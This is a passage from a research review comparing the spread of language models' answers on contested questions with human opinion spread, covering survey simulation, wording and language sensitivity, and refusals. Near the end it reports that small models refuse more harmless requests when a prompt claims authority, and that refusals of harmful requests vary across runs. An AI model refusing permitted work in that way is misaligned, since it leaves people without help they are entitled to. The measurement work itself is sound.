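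The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question. Their standard deviation averaged 24 percent of the human figure when Lam and colleagues split the questionnaire over several calls, and 23 percent when they put all the questions in one prompt. These are ratios of standard deviations, although the researchers sometimes call them shares of the variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and squaring the ratio for each question before averaging gives about 10 percent. The simulated variance includes differences between personas as well as between runs, so run-to-run variance can't have averaged more than about 10 percent of the human variance.

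The average includes some questions that aren't really contested. On seven of them, including theft, bribery and terrorism, every simulated respondent said the act was never justifiable, and most real respondents were close to that view. The model also gave only one answer to an eighth question, about immigration. Leaving out all eight raises the average share of the standard deviation from 24 to 34 percent, which is still strong compression.

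Comparing only averages can miss how much less a model's answers vary than people's. On whether euthanasia is justifiable, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the simulated average was 4.34 and the human average 4.06, but the standard deviations were 1.18 and 3.17. The model came much closer to the human spread on homosexuality, where its standard deviation was 70 percent of the human one.

Experts are a harder test because their disagreements are often well documented and involve many connected questions. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compares the answers of 277 professional philosophers with those of seven models given personas built from the philosophers' profiles. With answers coded from 0 to 1, the average variance per question was 0.062 among the philosophers. Among the models it ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet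 4.5, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large.

This comparison used a temperature of 0 and one answer per persona, so it measures differences between personas and reveals little about how much answers vary between runs. The human figure also contains noise. If the philosophers' answers were as noisy as those of the American panel that Ahn and colleagues studied, their lasting disagreement would have a variance of about 0.038, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would no longer look compressed, though GPT-5.1 still would. Professional philosophers probably have steadier views on philosophy than the public has on survey questions, but only a retest could settle this.

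A simulated population can also have too few combinations of views. Shi and Haupt found that the models tied philosophers' positions too closely to their specialties and to their other positions. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) found a similar pattern for the American public. Across 28 models, the personas' attitudes on 52 questions were more tightly linked than real people's, so one answer was a better guide to the rest.

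Some comparisons look better. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) simulated physicists and philosophers of science, and the results differed from those of the human groups by an average of only 8.4 and 8.9 percentage points. Differences this small rule out a model that always gives the same answer to each evenly divided question, but they don't show whether the spread was too narrow. If people split 70–30, a model that is 8 points off could split 78–22, which is less spread, or 62–38, which is more.

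### Arguments in free text

People who agree on a conclusion can still give different reasons for it, and multiple-choice questions don't capture this variety. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A judge model extracted each essay's main argument and decided which arguments substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, its overlap judgments agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93 percent of the time.

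Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, but only 3.4 percent of the models' arguments were. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in a sample of up to five made substantially the same one. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping the excess, compared with two of nine human writers. The *Times* may have invited its writers partly for their differing views, so a random sample of people might have been less varied.

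The 3.4 percent figure mostly shows how alike the models are, rather than how much one model's answers vary between runs. Kim and colleagues ran each model several times per debate, but then chose one representative argument per model and compared the five.

Their evidence on single models is less extreme. In one condition, they gave a model the main argument, biography and tone of different human writers and had it produce supporting arguments. When the same model wrote for different people, an average of 18.4 percent of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0 percent for human writers who shared a main argument.

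In another condition, each model had to write a varied set of essays in one reply. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, which made Gemini's essays more varied than the human ones. But a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and many of the new arguments the models produced matched none of the human ones.

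Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model at a temperature of 1.0. They compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. With a different sampling method and a temperature of 2.0, 61 percent of pairs were still above 0.8.

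This is good evidence that answers vary little from run to run, but it can't show compression without a human benchmark. Two people's metaphors about time would also resemble each other more than two texts on unrelated subjects. Most of the requests were for creative or practical writing, so the results may not carry over to contested questions.

### Dilemmas that divide people

A model that tends to repeat one answer should match people well when they agree and badly when they don't. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members judge whether someone behaved acceptably. For each dilemma, they ran each model once per human judgment, about 32 times on average, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

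The models came close to the human shares when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average and often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable." A mixed panel of models was off by about 30 points.

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always sides with the majority is off by 5 points on a 95–5 dilemma and by 45 points on a 55–45 one, even if it understands both equally well. Compression would therefore widen the gap on its own, so the widening isn't separate evidence that models reason worse about hard cases. The models did sometimes vary their answers, since their error on nearly even splits was 34 points and a constant answer would be off by about 50.

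The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to hide their origin. Some of the difference may also come from details that the rewriting changed.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 types, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common types made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's.

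Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model different values to weigh in each run. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. These frequencies form the base distribution *G*₀.
2. For each topic *t*, estimate a distribution *G*ₜ that can depart from the base, using the model *G*ₜ ~ Dirichlet(*αG*₀). A larger *α* keeps topics closer to the base; the researchers set it to 10.
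3. For each run on a dilemma, draw a profile of a few weighted values from its topic's distribution.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask for a verdict based on it.

The method reduced the average difference from people's verdicts to 8 points, compared with 22 for the mixed panel. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values dropped to 51.3 percent of mentions. Profiles based on six broad moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, did not improve the results, which suggests that the detail in the 60 values matters.

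Two random samples of 32 people from the same population would differ by about 8 points on average across dilemmas like these, and by about 10 on evenly divided ones. The overall difference of 8 is therefore about as low as a perfect simulation could get, and the difference of 5 on the divided dilemmas is lower than even a perfect simulation should get, unless those dilemmas had far more comments than average. The researchers also built the profiles from human explanations in the same dataset they tested the method on, so it may work less well on new dilemmas. The method needs a large set of human explanations, and because it changes the prompt in each run, it doesn't make the model's answers to a fixed prompt more varied.

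### Why a compressed model can look extreme

Suppose 55 percent of people favor a policy and 45 percent oppose it, and a model answers in favor in every run. The model's answers have zero spread, so it compresses disagreement completely. But its average position is 100 percent in favor, compared with 55 percent for the public. Someone who looks only at the average could conclude that the model holds an extreme opinion, when it may just be giving the more common answer every time.

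On a graded scale, a model's compressed answers look extreme only if they cluster near one end. In the survey from Singapore, people could disagree (0), find it hard to say (1) or agree (2) that immigration fills important job vacancies. The human average was 1.24, while GPT-5.4's was 2.00 with almost no variation, so the model looked much more certain than the public. Its answers on the death penalty were also compressed, with about a fifth of the human standard deviation, but they didn't look extreme because they averaged 5.39 on the ten-point scale, near the middle.

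Models can also converge on a hedged answer. In the *Times* debates, the models were more alike than the human writers and also more moderate. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4 percent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1 percent of the human essays.

An early study of moral choices found the opposite tendency. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) gave 10,000 such scenarios to GPT-4 and 50,000 each to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. It measured the strength of a preference as the change in a group's chance of survival when one attribute changed and the others varied at random. For example, if people spare the larger group in 60 percent of cases, their preference for saving more lives is 60 − 40 = 20 points, while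 a model that spares the larger group every time scores 100.

GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people for saving humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and law-abiding pedestrians over those who crossed on red. All the models except Llama 2 favored women over men more strongly than people did. Takemoto concluded that models might make more "uncompromising decisions" than people. But Llama 2 was fairly neutral between humans and pets, and PaLM 2 leaned slightly toward saving the smaller group. PaLM 2 often justified that choice by claiming that fewer people would die, so some of its apparent preferences may have come from misreading the scenario.

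The study can't show whether any of these models was more uncompromising than an individual person. The human figures are averages across people with different priorities, so they can show a mild preference even if every person follows a strict rule. If 60 percent of people always spared the larger group and 40 percent always spared the smaller one, the average preference would be only 20 percentage points. Takemoto also varied the scenarios instead of repeating them, so the results show how consistently a model applied a preference across cases, but not how much its answers would vary if it were asked the same question many times.

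## Changing the wording, format or language of the question

Repeated runs of one prompt can't reveal wording spread, so researchers also put several versions of a question to the same model.

### Which changes should leave the answer alone

The researcher puts each version to the model in a new conversation, either at a temperature of zero or several times, and records which position each answer expresses. The hard part is choosing versions that should get the same answer.

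| Change | What a consistent model does | What can reasonably alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Gives the same answer | A word with another meaning or a political association |
| Reversed statement ("should" and "should not") | Agrees with at most one of the two | Little, though a model may reject both if it thinks the act is allowed but not required |
| Shuffled options | Picks the same option in its new place | Nothing |
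| Free text instead of multiple choice | Takes the same side | Room for conditions and middle positions |
| Translation | Gives the same answer | An inexact translation, or a phrase such as "the government" that now suggests another country |

Some rewordings should change the answer, and a model fails if its answer barely changes in those cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios before and after rewordings that appear to have changed their meaning. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, Llama 3.1's by 1.18 and GPT-4's by 0.42. Treating these rewordings as paraphrases would make people wrongly appear about five times as inconsistent as GPT-4.

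### Eight thousand questions and 165 people

Moore and colleagues put several versions of a question to people as well as models, which few studies of how answers vary with wording have done. GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrases and translations. The questions covered controversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, such as euthanasia and nuclear power, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving and Mount Fuji. There were about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, or 3,793 on 180 topics without the translations.

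The main tests used GPT-4o and several open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the model's probability for each answer. They scored each question's set of versions with the divergence measure described earlier, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.46 for a complete flip.

The 165 human participants answered only controversial questions about American topics, in English. One group of 81 answered paraphrases, and the other 84 people answered related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. The large models were at least as consistent as these people on both tests. Across related questions, for example, inconsistency averaged 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the post-trained Llama 3.

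The models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. The gap was largest for models such as Llama 3, which was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics. For GPT-4o, the difference was about 17 percent. Post-trained models were generally less consistent than their base versions, especially across related questions. Llama 3 seems to be an exception on paraphrases, although the paper's text and one of its captions are hard to reconcile on this point.

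The paraphrase test gives no sign that large models amplify the spread in answers across different wordings. It is less clear whether they reduce it, because people could only answer yes or no, while the models' scores used probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent in one version and 45 percent in another, it scores about 0.04. A person whose leaning shifts just as little, but who answers yes once and no once, scores the maximum of 0.46. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates human inconsistency, and the gap between people and models narrowed when they used a measure based only on final answers.

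The difference between controversial and uncontroversial topics isn't evidence of amplification either, because nobody asked the participants about uncontroversial topics. Their answers might have shown the same difference or a larger one.

Some of the difference in consistency between controversial and uncontroversial topics may also come from how the questions were written. A yes expressed support for the topic in 94 percent of the uncontroversial American questions but in only 65 percent of the controversial ones. A model that answered yes to everything would look almost perfectly consistent about Thanksgiving and quite inconsistent about euthanasia. One euthanasia question asked whether legal euthanasia "could be misused," and many supporters of legalization would also say yes to that. Paraphrases avoid this problem because a yes means the same thing in every version.

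The post-training result compares models only with each other. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 across related questions, so post-training moved the model toward the human figure of 0.29 without reaching it.

### Small changes on a political test

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found much less stability. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned." Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," with no neutral option. The researchers wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition, for instance asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion."

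At a temperature of zero, Mistral 7B agreed with 14 of the 62 propositions under some wordings of the prompt and disagreed with them under others. GPT-3.5 did the same with 23. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view." For each model, the two most distant results on the test's political chart were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020.

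Röttger and colleagues write that models are clearly much less stable than people, but they didn't test any people. Moore and colleagues did, and they reached the opposite conclusion about larger models. The studies also measured inconsistency differently. Röttger and colleagues marked a proposition as unstable if even one of ten answers contradicted the others, while Moore and colleagues averaged over all the versions. A nearly undecided model could therefore flip often in the first study but show little inconsistency in the second.

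Larger models may well be more consistent, but not every new model is. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models with European survey respondents, found that DeepSeek's models and Mistral Medium 3.5 were less consistent than Moore and colleagues' results would suggest. The inconsistency seems to have appeared across repeated calls, so it may be variation between runs.

### How much happens on factual questions too

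Rewording can also change a model's answers to questions that have a right answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on benchmark questions in six wordings and found that 15 to 30 percent of the questions received more than one answer. Contradictory answers on a political test therefore don't necessarily show that a model's political positions are unstable.

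Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made the comparison directly. They applied the same changes to factual and opinion questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at a temperature of zero. Their score is the share of versions that received a model's most common answer:

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
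| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| New answer labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| New layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| New option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

When questions were paraphrased, about 6 percent of answers to factual questions and 11 percent of answers to opinion questions differed from the most common answer. Factual questions therefore showed more than half as much instability as opinion questions. Changing the prompt's layout affected answers more than changing its wording, and the gap between factual and opinion questions was also larger.

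The figures for option order may be wrong. Kamal and colleagues describe how they matched new labels to the original ones, but they don't clearly say that they matched shuffled options by content. If "agree" moves from B to C, a model that chooses "agree" both times is consistent, but comparing only the letters would count its answer as changed. They did track the correct option when they shuffled questions that had one, but opinion questions have no correct option.

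### Reversed statements and the pull toward agreement

Reversed statements are a cleaner test than paraphrases because logic determines which combinations of answers are consistent. Nobody can coherently agree both that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment and that it should not. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on pairs like this for 14 dilemmas, with 30 runs of each statement. They counted a model as endorsing the act if it agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not."

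Four small open models endorsed the act in 24 percent of their answers to the first form and 77 percent of their answers to the second. This means they rejected each statement about three-quarters of the time, whether it supported or opposed the act. Commercial models were mostly more consistent, but agreement between models fell from 73 to 59 percent when "should" became "should not."

Rejecting both statements can be reasonable if an act is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun checked by hand and found one such judgment in 198 labeled responses. They also found that the agree-or-disagree count overstated real endorsement by 38 percent, partly because it counted hedged answers as either agreement or disagreement. The instability is therefore real but smaller than the raw 53-point swing. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce it, so random variation between runs isn't the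 cause.

A model can also have an agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Reversed statements make it possible to separate this bias from the model's position. Suppose a model rates its agreement from −2 to 2, with *x*₊ for a statement and *x*₋ for its reversal. A simple estimate is

position = (*x*₊ − *x*₋)/2 and agreement bias = (*x*₊ + *x*₋)/2.

If the model gives 1.2 to "abortions should be legal" and −0.4 to "abortions should not be legal," its position is 0.8 in favor and its agreement bias is 0.4. Using only the first statement would give a position of 1.2.

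Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, used the same idea to study conversations. They gave two copies of a model opposing or similar opinions on one of 12 statements and had them exchange arguments for five rounds. After each round, they measured both copies' agreement with the statement and with its reversal. They modeled each change of opinion as a sum of pulls, including the other copy's current opinion and three biases:

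| Bias | Pull on an agent whose opinion is *x* |
|---|---|
| Topic | *β*₁(±*b* − *x*), where *b* is the model's usual position and the sign changes when the statement is reversed |
| Agreement | *β*₂(2 − *x*), which points toward full agreement in both cases |
| Anchoring | *β*₃(*x*₁ − *x*), where *x*₁ is the first speaker's opening opinion; it applies only to the second speaker |

Each *β* is the estimated strength of a bias in the conversations, and every bias weakens over the rounds. The topic bias had the most explanatory power on its own. The agreement bias differed sharply between models: it was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, negative in Qwen 2.5 7B, and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1. If Llama and Qwen were compared on statements that all lean the same way politically, their different tendencies to agree could therefore look like a political difference.

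The anchoring bias was mostly negative, meaning the second speaker tended to move away from the first speaker's opening position, but it predicted very little. It also differs from a preference for the first option in a list, which shuffling the options would reveal. Brockers and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison, so they can't say whether people show weaker or stronger biases.

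Researchers can also test for agreement bias without reversing the statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) first asks a neutral question that names both options, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void," and then asks whether the clause is valid, yes or no. If the model answers "yes" more often than it answered "valid," it may be favoring agreement.

### Legal questions in nine forms

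Judges sometimes have to decide what an ordinary speaker would understand by a word in a contract, and an American federal judge has reported asking language models this kind of question. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much the answer depends on the form of the question. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device counts as a car "accessory," and presented each dispute in nine forms. Some forms asked whether the policy covered the claim, some whether it did not, and some whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage.

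Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute got the same verdict in all nine forms, and flipping a coin for every answer would produce about eight. Without the four most troublesome forms, 34 percent of the combinations were consistent, compared with about 6 percent for coin flips.

Misread negatives may explain much of the instability in the first result. Models in the study often answered the positive version of a negated question. A model that did this every time would fail the nine-form test on all 138 disputes, even if its view of each one never changed. The mistake is just as serious for a lawyer who relies on the answer, but it isn't a change in how the model interprets the contract.

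A consistent model isn't necessarily a good one, either. On the five easier forms, the smallest Llama base model was consistent in 109 disputes, more than GPT-4's 92. But when asked the plain yes-or-no question, it said the policy covered the claim in all 138 disputes, so it was hardly responding to the facts.

The human data came from an earlier experiment with about 30 judgments per dispute. GPT-4 came closest to people on the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. It could predict the majority's view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". Other forms of the question gave worse results, and on one of them the post-trained Llama 70B was more likely to say "covered" when fewer people did.

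These comparisons show that how well a model matches human judgment depends on the wording, but they can't show amplification because the participants saw only one form of the question. People might also get confused when asked whether they disagree that someone is not covered.

### Three ways to respond to a politician

Most users don't ask multiple-choice questions, so Röttger and colleagues also had their two models write about each proposition in ten kinds of free text, such as a blog post, while still requiring a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in most multiple-choice versions but disagreed in most free-text versions. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

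Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the one-way pattern suggests that the format shifted the answers, perhaps because the models were more likely to agree when choosing from a list. Within free text, the models were somewhat more consistent than before. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts by real politicians. They collected 4,600 posts from 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and asked models to respond in three ways: by answering five multiple-choice questions about whether they supported the post's position, by writing a reply, and by writing a comment to appear above the quoted post. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, classified the replies and comments.

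The main comparison used one model, Gemma 3 12B, and 2,000 posts. The researchers dropped 540 posts for which fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. All three methods gave the same stance on 714 of the remaining 1,460 posts, which is 48.9 percent of those posts and 35.7 percent of the original 2,000.

Multiple-choice answers matched the replies in 59.8 percent of cases and the comments in 55.4 percent. The paper also labels a third figure, 75.8 percent, as multiple choice against comments, but it probably compares replies with comments. If so, the two kinds of free text agreed with each other but not with the multiple-choice answer in 27 percent of cases, which again points to an effect of the format.

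Some of the disagreement comes from the judge model's errors, but the paper's two checks suggest very different amounts. In a validation sample, the judge model classified 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly. If errors at those rates were independent, the three methods would agree only 71 percent of the time even for a model whose stance never changed. Judge errors could then explain up to 29 of the 51 percentage points of disagreement. But two annotators who checked 30 of the disagreements by hand found only three wrong labels, so errors affected at most a tenth of those cases. Both samples are small, and the 30 cases were drawn from the six most common patterns of disagreement rather than at random.

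The annotators found other causes more often. Of the 90 responses, three for each of the 30 cases, 22 expressed a stance weakly or with qualifications, so a small difference in tone could separate "support" from "neutral." Ten addressed a side issue instead of the post's main claim, and seven judged a person, country or group instead of the proposed action. A change of focus therefore affected at most 17 responses. Nine cited a lack of context, and five were refusals, all in the multiple-choice format. One response can have more than one of these problems, so the counts can't be added to give a share of the disagreement.

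Osman and colleagues also found mixed evidence that post-training makes models less consistent. Across the five multiple-choice questions, agreement fell from 61 to 50 percent for Gemma 3 12B after post-training and from 57 to 54 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose from 57 to 62 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. When they left out neutral and unsure answers, post-training didn't reduce consistency in any of the three models. Post-training had made neutral answers more common, so much of the lost consistency came from models switching between taking a stance and answering neutrally. This can't explain Moore and colleagues' main results, because their questions generally offered no neutral option.

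### The same question in four languages

A model may also take a different position in another language. Moore and colleagues tested this by translating their controversial American questions into Chinese, German and Japanese, which gave 780 to 792 questions in each language. Models were most consistent when asked in English, even Yi, a model from a Chinese company. GPT-4o showed the smallest difference between languages.

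Flawed questions could explain part of this. Fluent readers checked sets of paraphrases in Chinese, German and Japanese, and judged that all the questions in a set meant the same thing for 389 of 562 sets (69 percent). On controversial topics, the figure was 73 percent for German, 69 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese. In English, two of the researchers checked the paraphrases themselves and removed only 3 of 657.

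The two checks aren't equally strict, because one bad paraphrase makes a whole set fail. But even if each set has four or five chances to fail, a pass rate of 69 percent implies that readers rejected roughly 7 to 9 percent of individual paraphrases, many times the rate in English. Either the paraphrases were worse in the other languages, or the authors were more lenient than outside readers would have been.

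An accurate translation can also change what a question refers to. One of the American questions asks whether "the government" should offer a path to citizenship to undocumented immigrants "living in the country." Someone reading it in German might take "the country" to mean Germany, so a model could answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent. The translated question should name the United States.

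Testing several paraphrases in each language helps to show whether the language itself matters. Suppose a model supports a policy in four of five English versions and one of five German versions. The variance between the languages is 0.09 and the average variance within them is 0.16, so most of the spread comes from wording. The gap between four and one could also be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about a fifth of the time if language made no difference. A researcher therefore needs many questions before attributing the difference to language.

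Moore and colleagues didn't test bilingual people, who were hard to recruit, so their study can't show whether models vary more between languages than people do.

### Telling real sensitivity from flawed paraphrases

When a model's answer seems to change with the wording, researchers should first check the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching and to scoring by the probabilities of fixed answers. Using a judge model that accepted differently phrased answers substantially reduced the variation. However, those benchmarks have right answers. On contested questions, a judge model can add errors, as it did for Osman and colleagues, so a person should check a sample of the changed answers.

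The next step is to check whether the versions mean the same thing. People who haven't seen the model's answers should compare each paraphrase with the original, one pair at a time, and say whether someone could reasonably answer the two differently. The researcher can then recalculate the wording spread without the pairs that could be answered differently. If the spread nearly disappears, most of it came from paraphrases that changed the meaning of the question.

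A paraphrase that shifts many unrelated models' answers in the same direction has probably changed the question's meaning or picked up a political association. If different paraphrases change different models' answers, the cause is more likely to be in the models. This test can fail when models share a weakness, as they seem to with negation, so it's worth asking the model to restate the question before it answers.

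Where probabilities are available, researchers can use them to tell a slight shift from a reversal. At a temperature of zero, the answer changes from yes to no whether the probability of yes falls from 52 to 48 percent or from 98 to 2 percent, but only in the first case were the two answers almost equally likely both times.

The most direct test is to have each person answer all the versions the model answered, preferably at separate times so that they don't just repeat their last answer from memory. If people change their answers on the same versions as the model does, the wording probably carries real information. If the model's answers change and people's don't, the model is showing wording amplification.

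## Separating refusals from answers

A small change in a prompt can make a model refuse to take a position when it otherwise would. A researcher who counts these refusals as changed answers will find more spread than one who discards them.

### Why models waver between answering and refusing

Post-training teaches a model to begin some replies with a refusal, such as "I can't help with that." To simplify, suppose the model has only two possible openings, a refusal and an answer, and the refusal's logit is higher by *d*. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a refusal is

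1/(1 + exp(−*d*)).

If *d* is 0.2, the model refuses in 55 percent of runs. A rewording that lowers *d* to −0.2 reduces the refusal rate only to 45 percent, but at temperature zero the model switches from always refusing to always answering. If *d* starts at 5, an equal drop lowers the refusal rate from 99.3 to 99.0 percent, and at temperature zero the model still always refuses. Refusals therefore add spread mainly on questions near the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses.

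Adding harmless context to a prompt can turn an answer into a refusal. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), four small open models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt began with a claim of authority that the models couldn't verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French.

Longer context can also make one model refuse less and another refuse more. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's information booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the votes when it got only a short German summary, but 13 percent when it got the full text. Grok 4.20 refused fewer than 9 percent with the German summary and 22 to 27 percent with longer German texts.

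Even an identical prompt can get a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds (starting points for the random choice of tokens) at each. A judge model labeled the responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. A request "flipped" if its five responses at one temperature didn't all get the same label. Depending on the model, 4.9 to 12.0 percent of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 12.6 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

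A request counts as a flip if even one of its five responses gets a different label, so these rates can make the models seem more erratic than they were. At a temperature of 1, the most common label still covered 94 percent of a request's responses on average. Flip rates also rise with the number of runs. A request that a model refuses 95 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of flipping in five runs and a 64 percent chance in 20.

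Some of the flips came from the judge model. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, and the judge labeled nine of these sets inconsistently. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips were therefore judge errors. If the judge was equally unreliable on all 876 requests, it would have produced about 51 flips even if Qwen had given five identical responses to every request. The judge was much more consistent on Llama 3.1 8B, giving mixed labels to only 1 of 643 identical sets.

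The flip rate also depends on the number of categories used to classify responses. Over all 20 runs of each request, 24.9 percent of requests flipped on average. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered this to 11.4 percent, so for more than half of the flipped requests, the responses varied only between refusal and partial compliance.

These percentages come from harmful requests, so they can't be applied to contested questions. The differences between topics may be more relevant. In Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, with the most common label covering an average of 57 percent of responses. For requests about self-harm, it covered 99 percent. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently where the limits of acceptable help are unclear. Those limits may be similarly unclear for contested questions, since a developer may want a model to discuss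 euthanasia without endorsing a side.

### Four ways of giving no position

Researchers use "refusal" for several kinds of output that call for different treatment:

| Output | Example for a question about euthanasia | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." | Refusal |
| Declining to take sides | "I don't take positions on this, but I can explain the law." | No position, with the reason recorded |
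| Balanced survey of views | Arguments for and against, with no conclusion | No position, or a full answer if the user asked for the arguments |
| Technical non-response | An empty reply or an error message | Missing data |

Declining to take sides, as some models in *MillStone* did, is different from refusing to discuss the subject. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* makes a related distinction by scoring unjustified refusals separately from answers that leave out legitimate viewpoints.

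The label should depend on what the response does, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify responses to harmful prompts this way in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. A researcher measuring positions should count these as answers but can still record the disclaimer.

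Studies differ on whether to count technical failures as refusals. Li and colleagues separately reported the 2 percent of their requests that safety filters blocked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, counted such blocks as refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a judge prompt that classed even empty or garbled output as refusal. Counting blocks as refusals makes sense in a study of what users receive, since a user gets no answer either way, but it is misleading in a study of a model's own behavior, because the filter may be a separate program.

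Automatic detection can miss refusals as well. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't" in responses to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one of their two datasets, the search at first missed 20 of 91 refusals because those refusals contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Including them raised Llama 3.1 8B's measured refusal rate for those prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for prompts about Americans.

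The closest human counterpart to a refusal is "don't know," but the two can mean different things. A person who says "don't know" may lack information, have mixed feelings or prefer not to tell the interviewer, whereas a model that declines to take sides may have plenty of information and be following its training. Surveys also usually record "don't know" as an answer, while many tests of models allow only yes or no. That restriction may provoke refusals, since all five refusals in the responses that Osman and colleagues checked by hand were in the multiple-choice format.

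Human and model percentages need the same denominator to be comparable. In the Napolitan News Service poll on physician-assisted suicide, 49 percent of all voters were in favor and 8 percent were unsure. Leaving out the unsure voters raises support to 53 percent. A researcher who discards a model's refusals should compare its remaining answers with the 53 percent figure, while one who keeps the refusals should use the 49 percent figure.

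### One hundred runs with several results

Suppose a model gets the same question about legalizing euthanasia 100 times. It supports legalization in 40 runs, opposes it in 10 and refuses in 50. With support as 1 and opposition as 0, the result depends on what the researcher does with the refusals:

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Support | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 0.16 |
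| Count them as opposition | 40% | 0.24 |
| Count them as support | 90% | 0.09 |
| Give each one a neutral 0.5 | 65% (average score) | 0.10 |

Gallup's 71–29 split on legal euthanasia has a variance of 0.21, so counting the refusals as opposition would suggest slight amplification, while the other three methods would suggest compression.

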